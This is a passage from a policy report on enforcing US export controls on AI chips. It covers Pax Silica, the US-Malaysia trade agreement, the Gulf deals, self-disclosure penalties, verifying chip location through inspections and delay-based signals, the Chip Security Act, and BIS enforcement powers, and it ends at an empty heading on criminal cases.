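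The Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding, so it can't oblige signatories to report or stop chip shipments. It relies on rewards instead. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* mentions "concierge" services to help signatories acquire American AI products.

Signing the Pax Silica declaration has not exempted countries from US controls. Singapore was a founding signatory, but eleven months later BIS named it as one of five countries with a high risk of diversion. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the UAE as a member in June, and the following month BIS gave two UAE companies licence-free access to AI chips. The declaration may have helped the UAE politically, but in both cases a BIS regulation determined who needed a licence.

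The June list did not include the other four high-risk countries (Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil) or Taiwan. A commitment among the signatories to share information about chip shipments would therefore have left out several of the places where investigators most need that information.

### The US-Malaysia trade agreement

The trade agreement that President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar signed on 26 October 2025 is much more specific. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) requires Malaysia to align its rules with every unilateral US export control "in force". Malaysian companies must not "backfill", meaning they cannot supply customers that American companies have to refuse. Malaysia must also cooperate with the aim of restricting its nationals' dealings with parties on the Entity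 List.

Taken literally, the clause would close the largest gap in Malaysia's chip directive, which applies only when a weapons link is suspected. But Malaysia has to align "through its domestic regulatory process", so the clause requires the government to change its rules and does not itself bind Malaysian traders. Until the rules change, Malaysian prosecutors would have no new offence to charge.

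The words "in force" are also ambiguous. They could refer to the US controls that existed when the two leaders signed, or to whatever controls the United States has at any given time. On the first reading, Malaysia never agreed to align with the November 2026 rule. On the second, it agreed in advance to follow rules that the United States had not yet written.

Article 5.3 requires Malaysia to combat transshipment, but it concerns the evasion of US import duties, not export controls. The main articles also contain nothing like the condition Anwar accepted in December 2026, under which chips made in Malaysia by American companies would go only to the United States.

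#### Is the agreement in force?

The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments confirm in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. It was still unratified in June 2026 (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026). Five opposition MPs had challenged it in court, and the government had asked the court to strike out their case (The Star, *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal*, 2026). In July the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised to consult MPs before deciding on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that the agreement had entered into force.

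Both governments still use it in negotiations. Washington was preparing new duties partly to replace tariffs that the US Supreme Court had struck down in February, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump administration set to unveil new tariffs after excess industrial capacity probe* (2026). On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods. The office was also considering a rate of up to 25% if it found the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026).

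Malaysia replied that the agreement limits US tariffs to 19%. Malaysian goods are already subject to a 10% tariff related to forced labour, so another 18% would bring the total to 28%, as Johari calculated in Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). Johari has a fair political point, but the agreement's text gives it less support, because Article 7.4 allows either side to impose additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices or protect its security, regardless of the other provisions.

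The same article would govern a breach of the export-control clause, and it creates no tribunal. A government that believes the other has broken the agreement can review its terms and act under its own domestic law, after consultations "when practicable". In practice, the United States would judge Malaysia's compliance and choose the penalty. Malaysia could do the same but has less leverage. Either government can leave the agreement with 180 days' notice.

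The clause already carries some risk for Malaysia, even though it probably isn't law yet. But the tariff threat is too general to enforce chip controls well. The agreement also covers farm goods, digital taxes and nuclear fuel, and there is no public evidence that chips will decide the tariff rate. A higher tariff would also hurt Malaysian furniture makers and glove factories that have no part in the chip trade.

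### The Gulf arrangements

The United States has deals on AI chips with both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Some of the terms are in published regulations and announcements, but others are known only from press reports or not at all.

| Country | Published terms | Reported or unpublished terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | July 2026 BIS rule; November 2025 approval for G42 to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent | Reported plan for up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42; full text of the May 2025 framework |
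| Saudi Arabia | November 2025 approval for the state-backed company Humain to buy up to the same number | Full terms of the November 2025 AI partnership; details of the security and reporting conditions |

The figure of 500,000 comes from press reports in May 2025 about a preliminary deal. It is a planned number and gives no one the right to receive chips. The US Commerce Department granted the 35,000-chip approvals subject to security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish in full.

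The UAE has since moved further than Saudi Arabia towards published rules. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which contains closer US partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) gives the reasons, including the UAE's military partnership with the US and its commitment to preventing diversion.

Under the new status, sellers of AI chips still need a licence unless the final recipient and all the end users are approved entities, according to Baker McKenzie. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* reports that the approved entities when the rule came out were G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Core42, its cloud business. G42 could therefore buy 1,000 H200s for its own use without a licence, but it would need one to sell 100 of them to an unapproved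 company in Dubai.

#### G42's assurances

G42 began making promises about chips well before it received this status. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, the two announced what they called a binding agreement, which gave the US and UAE governments assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. G42 was already under American pressure over its links to China, and it reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. It later created what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with separate security and compliance controls for American chips.

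The full text of the 2024 agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a breach or who decides. Microsoft has a reason to enforce it, since a scandal at G42 would endanger its investment and its export licences. But Microsoft also profits from selling computing power in Abu Dhabi, which may make it less willing to find that G42 has broken the rules.

The July rule gives BIS a simpler way to enforce G42's promises. Steptoe notes that the approved status of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If BIS is unhappy with what it learns, it can let the status lapse without proving a violation. This gives a company that wants tens of thousands of new chips a strong incentive to keep its promises, though letting the status lapse wouldn't recover any chips already delivered.

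### Reporting one's own violations

US and foreign companies that find they have broken US export rules can report themselves to BIS through voluntary self-disclosure. For a significant violation, the company sends an initial notification and then has 180 days to submit a full account. It can report minor violations in a shorter form and group them together.

The reward is a lower starting point for the penalty. Under BIS's guidelines, self-disclosure halves the maximum base penalty, which BIS then adjusts for such things as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme. For an unlicensed sale of 100 H200 servers worth $30 million, the base amounts would be:

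| How BIS classes the violation | Company reports it | BIS finds out another way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not egregious | Up to $15 million | Up to $30 million |
| Egregious | Up to $30 million | Up to $60 million |

Two settlements from 2026 fit this pattern. The German company Bosch sold about $72.4 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its affiliates without the licence that a foreign direct product rule required. It disclosed the sales and agreed to a penalty of about $36.2 million, half their value. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, and its Korean subsidiary made illegal shipments worth $126 million and agreed to pay about $252 million, which is twice the shipments' value and the legal maximum.

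Applied Materials paid four times as much as Bosch per dollar of goods, but disclosure probably explains only part of the difference. BIS credits Bosch with reporting itself and doesn't mention a disclosure by Applied Materials. However, Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, which suggests that BIS considered its violation egregious, and that finding alone doubles the base amount.

The discount is also smaller than it looks to a company deciding whether to confess. Take the top row of the table, assume that BIS would impose the full base amount, and let *p* be the chance that BIS would find out anyway:

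Expected penalty if silent = *p* × $30 million

Penalty if disclosed = $15 million

The two are equal when *p* is 50%, and the same is true for the bottom row. On penalties alone, a company gains from disclosure only if it thinks BIS is more likely than not to discover the sale.

Established companies have further reasons to report. BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, and managers may fear criminal charges. A company also generally needs BIS's permission to service goods it knows were exported illegally, so staying silent can make it harder to keep supporting a customer. A small reseller with no service business has little reason to confess, so BIS learns more from self-disclosures about careless multinationals than about professional smugglers.

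### Turning a promise into a legal duty

Suppliers can ask buyers not to resell chips without permission and to sign the end-user certificates that some governments require. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* recommends that data-centre operators and their suppliers also include in their contracts audit rights, grounds for suspending or ending them, and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks.

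A contract usually binds only the companies that sign it. If a server builder makes a distributor promise not to sell to China, the distributor has to obtain the same promise from the reseller, and the reseller from the data centre. The builder may find it hard to sue anyone further down the chain. It may also be reluctant to sue a good customer over servers the customer has paid for.

Governments can make such promises more useful by requiring them. Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to include a clause forbidding re-export to Russia in many foreign contracts. The contract must contain adequate remedies for a breach, and an exporter that learns of one must report it to its own government. The foreign buyer is bound only by contract, but the exporter breaks EU law if it leaves out the clause or fails to report a breach it knows about. The EU has no equivalent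 requirement for AI chips going to China.

A licence condition can make a voluntary check legally binding. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an exporter can check its chips voluntarily or because BIS requires it as a condition of export. Suppose a Malaysian data centre tells Nvidia it will send a list of serial numbers every six months. If it stops after a year, Nvidia can complain or refuse further sales. If BIS makes the same report a licence condition, failing to send it violates the EAR.

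BIS already does something similar for data centres through Validated End User status, a form of advance approval that requires them to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The January 2026 policy on H200s for China also turns promises into conditions, including Chinese buyers' promise to screen their remote customers.

Even if a licence has no special condition, statements made to BIS to obtain it remain in effect under § 764.2(g) of the EAR, and whoever made them must notify BIS in writing of any material change in the facts or in their intentions. If a company in Jakarta tells BIS that it will use ten servers itself and then decides to sell them, it should notify BIS as soon as it decides, before moving any of the servers.

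### One shipment under three systems

None of the published arrangements described above has resellers voluntarily report onward shipments of AI chips. The closest recent measure is in the November rule, which requires sellers to report when they use its exclusion for American-headquartered buyers. Any example of purely voluntary notification therefore has to be hypothetical.

Take the earlier plan to ship ten H200 servers from Johor to Jakarta on 1 March 2027, and suppose the buyer secretly intends to resell them in Hangzhou. At $300,000 each, the servers are worth $3 million.

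Under the imagined voluntary scheme, the Johor company emails the Malaysian, Indonesian and US governments a list of serial numbers and the buyer's name, then ships the servers the same day. An official who recognises the buyer might stop the sale with a phone call. The company would break no rule by sending nothing.

Malaysia's 30-day notice requirement, backed by criminal penalties, would give the ministry time to examine the buyer and require a permit. But an honest seller would have no reason to suspect this buyer of a weapons link, so the directive's text would not require it to give notice.

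The US licence requirement applies whether or not anyone is suspicious. The company must wait for BIS to approve the named buyer and use, and BIS can add conditions such as inspections or a ban on resale.

| Event | Voluntary notice | Malaysian statutory notice | US licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller ships without telling anyone | No penalty | Offence if the directive required notice | Violation |
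| Seller knowingly names a false buyer | Penalty only if another law covers the lie | Possible offence | Violation |
| Jakarta buyer resells to Hangzhou | No penalty | No Malaysian offence by the buyer alone | Violation by the buyer, unless BIS approves the resale |

The licence would not necessarily stop the servers from reaching Hangzhou. If the buyer lied convincingly, BIS might approve the sale and learn the truth only after they arrived. It would then have a signed statement, a named company and grounds for a civil penalty of up to $6 million, twice the servers' value. Collecting the penalty from a small Indonesian company with no American assets would be difficult, although BIS could also ban the company from receiving further exports.

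### What voluntary schemes are good for

Supporters of voluntary schemes can point to their speed. Pax Silica more than tripled its membership in eight months, while the US-Malaysia agreement was still unratified more than a year after it was signed. Governments can also agree to exchange names before their parliaments have decided what to ban.

Binding rules can be quick when the legal power already exists. Malaysia's chip directive took effect the day the ministry issued it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS filed its November rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and that the rule was in force three days later. Deciding what to do had taken longer, since BIS had spent eighteen months without a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. A voluntary scheme doesn't avoid that delay if the governments disagree about which buyers are dangerous.

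Voluntary schemes also interfere less with sovereignty, which matters a great deal in Malaysia. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) includes the question of whether Article 5.2 could undermine the country's sovereignty. The ministry maintained that the agreement fully safeguards sovereignty and policy autonomy, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025). That claim is easier to defend while Malaysia still decides how to change its own law than it would be if aligning with US controls meant automatically adopting every later American restriction.

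A government can keep control of its policy without relying on voluntary notices. Malaysia can impose binding duties under its own law, investigate breaches with its own officers and decide what to share with Washington. Sovereignty is therefore a stronger reason to avoid copying American rules than to avoid binding rules.

The most promising argument for voluntary notification is that it could give enforcement agencies more information. Honest companies may report a suspicious order sooner if they can do so informally, without fearing that they are admitting an offence. Nvidia or a server builder, for example, could warn a small agency about a buyer the agency had never heard of. But information is also where voluntary schemes are weakest, because people planning to divert chips will keep quiet or send a false notice.

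A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 shipments leave a country and five of them are diversions. Under a voluntary scheme, 80% of the 95 honest exporters send a notice and none of the diverters do:

Honest exporters who stay silent = 95 − 76 = 19

Share of silent shipments that are diversions = 5 ÷ (19 + 5) = 21%

An official who investigates the silent shipments will mostly find honest companies that didn't bother with the form. Now suppose that notice is compulsory for every shipment, and all but one of the honest exporters comply:

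Share of silent shipments that are diversions = 5 ÷ (1 + 5) = 83%

Under the compulsory rule, a missing notice is a good reason to investigate. The numbers are invented. Some diverters would file false notices instead, but investigators could check those notices and prosecutors could bring charges for lying. Under either rule, officials can spot unreported shipments only if they have another record of the chips, such as import data or serial numbers. Malaysia lacks such a record and would need one before even a compulsory notice worked this well.

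Voluntary cooperation is most useful between governments that expect to keep dealing with each other, and between companies and agencies when both want to avoid a bad sale. Malaysia could require notice for every export of an AI chip above its technical thresholds, whether or not anyone suspects a weapons link. This would remove the dispute over who has to file the form and would add little cost for honest exporters who already follow the ministry's guideline. It would not stop a sale to an ordinary company in Hangzhou unless Malaysia also gave its officials the power to refuse one.

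## Checking that chips stay where they were licensed

Suppose BIS licenses the sale of 125 H200 servers, holding 1,000 chips, to a data centre in Johor. The licence names the buyer, the site and the use, but it doesn't show where the servers are a year later. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that US chip controls assume somebody can verify the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Sellers, auditors and officials have to rely on separate checks, some before the servers ship and some for years afterwards.

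### Screening the buyer and its owners

The seller's compliance staff normally make the first check. They collect the buyer's name, address, incorporation date and accounts, and sometimes compare them with the local business register. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the seller also record shareholding percentages, the ultimate owners, the directors and the address of the data centre, then screen all the names against US restricted-party lists. Commercial software can do most of this, so the cost is mainly subscriptions and staff time, which is small compared with an order worth about $37.5 million.

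*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, traced the corporate structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. But ownership searches will miss a well-hidden owner if the database has old or missing records, and they describe the buyer only on the day of the search. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of ownership screening as medium. They rate checking whether an order suits the buyer's line of business as low, because a front company can claim a suitable one.

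The seller also has a financial reason not to check too closely where its chips go. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Caro (2026) argues in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that the company built its business so that it never needed to know where its chips ended up.

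Independent auditors could check that sellers do the screening. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would accredit the auditors, and sellers would upload a report on every customer buying more than a set number of chips. Software would then compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find large customers with no report. No such accreditation system exists yet.

### Checking the papers and the delivery

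BIS, an auditor or the seller's own staff can take a random sample of chips and trace them through invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts. The quantities, names and destinations should match the licence, and the weight should fit the number of servers. At roughly 130 kilograms each, 125 servers weigh about 16,250 kilograms before packaging, so an air waybill for 10,000 kilograms would need an explanation. Even a matching weight doesn't prove that the cargo flown to Malaysia was the licensed servers.

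Reviewing documents is one of the cheapest ways to check that chips stay where they were licensed, and language models could do much of the reading. BIS already has the power to do this, though Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so. They rate the method low because documents are easy to forge.

A warehouse receipt is also weak evidence of delivery if the company that signs it plans to divert the goods. Chip companies have sometimes sent employees to follow a shipment from the factory and account for every sealed crate, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes as expensive and open to abuse. US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in some chip shipments, but only those already under investigation, according to the Reuters report carried in Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking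 devices in AI chip shipments*. A tracker in the packaging can show that a crate went to the wrong city, but it can't track a server after someone removes it from the crate.

### Visiting the data centre

BIS calls its own visits "end-use checks". Officials carry out a pre-licence check to establish whether a proposed buyer is a real business that could plausibly use the goods, and a post-shipment verification to look for the goods after delivery. Export control officers posted to US embassies and consulates make many of these visits, while embassy commercial staff and agents travelling from the United States make others.

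BIS has few officers for the amount of trade. In 2024 it had about a dozen of these posts worldwide, and one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia. It completed roughly 1,500 checks in the 2023 fiscal year, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. Newer official totals do not appear to be public.

An American officer has no police powers in Johor, so the host government has to agree to the visit and the company has to let the officer in. Under a 2004 understanding, China's Commerce Ministry arranges the visits there and sends an official along. Host governments can also weaken a check without refusing it, for example by insisting on two weeks' notice, which gives a dishonest operator time to prepare.

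On site, inspectors compare serial numbers with BIS's records. They don't need to read all 1,000. If 100 of the chips are missing and the inspectors choose 30 serial numbers at random from the list, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only ten chips are missing, the same sample has about a 26% chance of revealing the loss. Visits are therefore much better at finding large-scale diversion than small thefts. The calculation also assumes that the labels are genuine and that BIS knows which chips should be there. However, BIS usually has only shipment totals for sites other than data centres with Validated End User status.

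People have staged inspections before, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of the staff who meet them, look for altered labels and confirm that the machines work. The strongest test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using the cryptographic key inside it, but this takes longer. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but recommend keeping it for high-risk exports because of the labour and travel involved.

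#### When a check is refused or fails

In October 2022 BIS adopted a timetable for cases where the host government obstructs a check. If BIS can't complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, it can start the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. Sellers can't use licence exceptions for a company on that list, and need a signed statement from it before sending goods that don't require a licence. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List.

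The Johor company could therefore lose most of its American supplies because officials in Kuala Lumpur did not answer a letter. This is hard on the company, but it gives businesses in the host country a reason to press their government to cooperate. This pressure appears to have had some effect in China. In December 2022 BIS removed more than twenty Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing checks on them.

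If the company itself refuses, BIS can reject its next application or list it, and the refusal may also breach a licence condition. Operators replace faulty chips and move servers between buildings, so a visit that finds fewer chips than expected doesn't prove diversion. But Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate the Johor company would replace four or five of its 1,000 chips a year. Breakdowns would not explain 100 missing chips, and BIS could revoke the licence or open an investigation.

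### Cameras and returned chips

Checking chips by video is cheaper than sending an inspector. Auditors can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee who carries a camera around the building. The main risk is a fake feed, which AI has made easier to produce. Auditors can reduce this risk by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald give both kinds of video a medium rating.

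They also suggest asking the owner to send a few chips, chosen at random by serial number, to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to meet the deadline. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a relabelled chip, and BIS would need a register of who owns which chip. They therefore suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion.

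### Measuring distance with a signal

All of these checks show where a chip was at one moment. Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based, can be repeated every day without anyone travelling. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near:

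Maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the Johor data centre in 5 milliseconds:

(5 ÷ 2) × 200 = 500 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. A 5-millisecond reply could come from at most 750 kilometres away, even over a radio link at the speed of light.

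A slow reply proves much less, because cables don't run straight, routers have queues, and the server's own software adds delay. Suppose the Johor chips can answer in 4 milliseconds but sometimes take 14. To avoid accusing honest owners, the verifier sets the limit at 14 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 1,400 kilometres. This still rules out Shenzhen, but the same limit would be useless in Taipei, which is only about 250 kilometres from the Chinese city of Fuzhou. Verifiers can improve the estimate by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time, and by placing more landmarks near sensitive borders.

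*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to estimate how much the error matters on mobile networks. It measures the gap between the fastest honest reply and a time limit that 99.9% of honest replies would meet. Each millisecond of that gap could hide about 100 kilometres of extra cable.

| Simulated network | Gap | Distance it could hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary 5G | 39.28 ms | About 3,900 km |
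| 5G tuned for short, steady delays | 2.60 ms | About 260 km |

The better figure comes from a simulation with one chip on an otherwise idle network. The design also needs a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so it can't be used on chips already sold. A limit set this way also produces false alarms. If BIS tested 100,000 chips that hadn't been moved once a day, about 100 replies would arrive late every day. Rajaraman and colleagues would therefore flag a chip only after it failed at least nine of its last 1,000 tests.

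A determined owner can attack the method, for example by taking control of a landmark server. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by tiny hardware differences instead. This was up to 100% accurate, but only in small tests.

#### Chips in storage and chips for rent

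A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so it can't respond to a timing test. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. A timing test could not have located any of them. A missing response is informative only if there is a deadline, such as a licence condition that every chip must report within 60 days of delivery. Even then, a chip that misses the deadline could already have been in the wrong country for most of the 60 days.

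Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with Chinese ties. The November 2026 rule on rented computing makes this gap more important, because a chip's owner can break the rule without moving the chip from where BIS licensed it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing cloud companies' billing records and logs of which customer had which machines. They rate these audits medium, partly because a customer can split its work between several providers.

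### How the two 2026 studies compare

Avellar and Grunewald published their study in August 2026 through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They chose ten checks that could be in place within about a year and rated how reliably each would catch three kinds of adversary: state-backed organisations, companies using shells or intermediaries, and brokers set up to divert chips. A high rating means all three would find the check hard to evade. The ratings are based on their judgement, not on tests.

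Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote the other study, *Tracking AI Chips*, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only two methods currently meet all four criteria. Feldgoise explains the study in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

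| Method | Avellar and Grunewald | CSET study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Delay-based verification | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Returning sample chips | High | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | Medium | Not secure enough |
| Inventory software | Not rated | Not secure enough |
| GPS or network mapping | Not rated | Not secure enough |

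The clearest disagreement is over returned chips. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner might send a replica or a different chip with a copied serial number, but they expect trained staff to notice. The CSET rating seems more realistic if embassy staff only read labels. Switching each chip on and testing its key would make the method much stronger, but embassies would then need test equipment as well as a storeroom.

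The studies also treat cost differently. Avellar and Grunewald weighed it qualitatively, but they put the cost of delay-based verification at less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Spread over a million chips, the higher annual figure would be $12.50 per chip a year, while an H200 costs about $37,500 as part of a server. Feldgoise and his co-authors simulated more than 10 million scenarios and compared how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not beat delay-based verification in any scenario.

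The result is strong for the range of assumptions they tried, but it compares only the cost of detection. After a late reply, BIS knows that something may be wrong, but someone still has to find out what happened. Both studies therefore recommend using the methods together, with signals for routine checks and visits for follow-up. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

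### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, could do part of this. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has also confirmed that it is developing a location check based on delays in communicating with its own servers, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install the software, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator can disable or remove it. In its present form, it is therefore mainly useful to owners who want to know where their own chips are.

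The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version, which would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to reveal illegal diversion reliably, "to the maximum extent practicable". As worded, the requirement seems to cover a chip already in a foreign data centre only when it next changes hands or moves to another country.

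The committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose between signals, periodic on-site audits and other options. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice. This is fair, although the department could write rules requiring surprise visits. A bigger risk is that the department accepts the weakest option. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations, which are only as reliable as the companies that sign them, among the possible mechanisms.

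The bill has advanced as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the text released on 8 December contains three of them and that the House could vote on it that week. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) notes that the text takes language from the Chip Security Act. Chip makers do not have to add anything until both chambers pass the defence bill and the President signs it.

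### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said to him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's summary. Researchers have also built a basic version of the tracking for Nvidia's H100. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is outright infeasible, but a prototype doesn't show how many false alarms a worldwide system would produce.

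Data-centre owners may also not want a foreign government to know where their machines are. Delay-based verification limits what that government would learn. The messages contain none of the customer's data, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as much less precise than GPS. A register of chips and their owners would make the method more useful, but it is more sensitive because it would show how much computing power each company has and where. Limiting who can search the register would therefore protect privacy more than changing the signal would.

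Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill explicitly forbids such features. But the passage it quotes provides only that the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Commerce Department therefore couldn't use the Act to demand one, but the Act doesn't appear to stop a company from adding one voluntarily. This matters because some proposals go further than tracking, such as the 5G design, which would halt a chip that kept failing its location test. Any software that communicates with outside servers also gives attackers a new target, even if it can't switch the chip off.

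One objection is that tracking will hurt sales because foreign customers will buy chips that don't report to an American company. Beijing summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over location tracking and other alleged security risks in its H20 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Buyers in other countries could have similar concerns, especially if they think Washington might later use the system for other purposes.

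Supporters answer that broad export restrictions reduce sales more than tracking would. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that verification would let BIS approve more exports without accepting more diversion. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* warns that blanket limits push demand away from US technology. These arguments are persuasive only if BIS relaxes controls in exchange for tracking. A Malaysian university that agreed to daily location checks would have a good case for buying its single server without an individual licence, but the November 2026 rule does not offer that exchange.

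## Investigating and punishing diversion

When inspectors find an empty rack or a chip fails its location test, BIS still has to work out who moved the servers, who knew, and what it can prove. Penalties could range from a warning letter for a careless reseller to prison for one that invented a customer.

### What the United States can do

BIS itself can take most of the steps below, but it refers criminal cases to the Justice Department, and customs officers or federal agents usually carry out seizures.

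| Action | What officials must show | Knowledge required | Maximum consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning letter | That a violation may have occurred | None | No penalty |
| Civil penalty | More likely than not | Usually none | Roughly $375,000 per violation, or twice the transaction's value if that is more |
| Denial of export privileges | More likely than not, or an existing conviction | Usually none | Loss of access to US exports, for up to 10 years if based on a conviction |
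| Entity List addition | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | None | Licence requirement with no end date |
| Seizure | Probable cause | Depends on the law used | Loss of the goods or money |
| Criminal charge under the export law | Beyond reasonable doubt | Wilful conduct | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation |

The fixed maximum civil penalty applies only to transactions under about $187,000, less than the price of one H200 server. For larger sales, the maximum is twice the transaction's value.

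In a civil case, BIS generally has to prove that the shipment happened and needed a licence, but not that the seller knew the rule. It can add a separate charge if the seller acted with "knowledge", which under the EAR includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. BIS can infer knowledge if the seller deliberately avoided the facts, so a manager who tells staff not to ask where the servers are going gains little protection.

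In criminal cases, prosecutors must prove that the seller acted wilfully. Courts generally take this to mean that the seller knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Sellers rarely put that knowledge in writing, so prosecutors look for behaviour that an honest trader would have no reason for, such as forging a delivery record. They often add a smuggling charge, which carries up to 10 years in prison.

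Sentences are usually well below the maximum. Federal guidelines have started at roughly five to six and a half years for a first offender who evades national-security export controls. A guilty plea normally lowers that range, and judges can depart from it.

A denial order also bars other people from helping the denied company obtain US exports. If BIS thinks a violation is about to happen, it can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without hearing from the company first, and it can renew the order.

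Adding a company to the Entity List requires much less proof because listing is formally a response to risk, not a punishment. The standard is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific and articulable facts (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A committee drawn from several departments adds companies by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove them (Federal Register, 2024). One department can therefore keep a company on the list even if all the others vote to remove it.

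Seizure works best before goods leave the United States, but officials can also try to seize a foreign seller's money if it is in an American bank. To keep seized property permanently, the government must go through a further process called forfeiture. In civil forfeiture, the government usually has to prove its case, but an older procedure for illegal exports can put the burden of proof on the owner.

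### The main criminal cases

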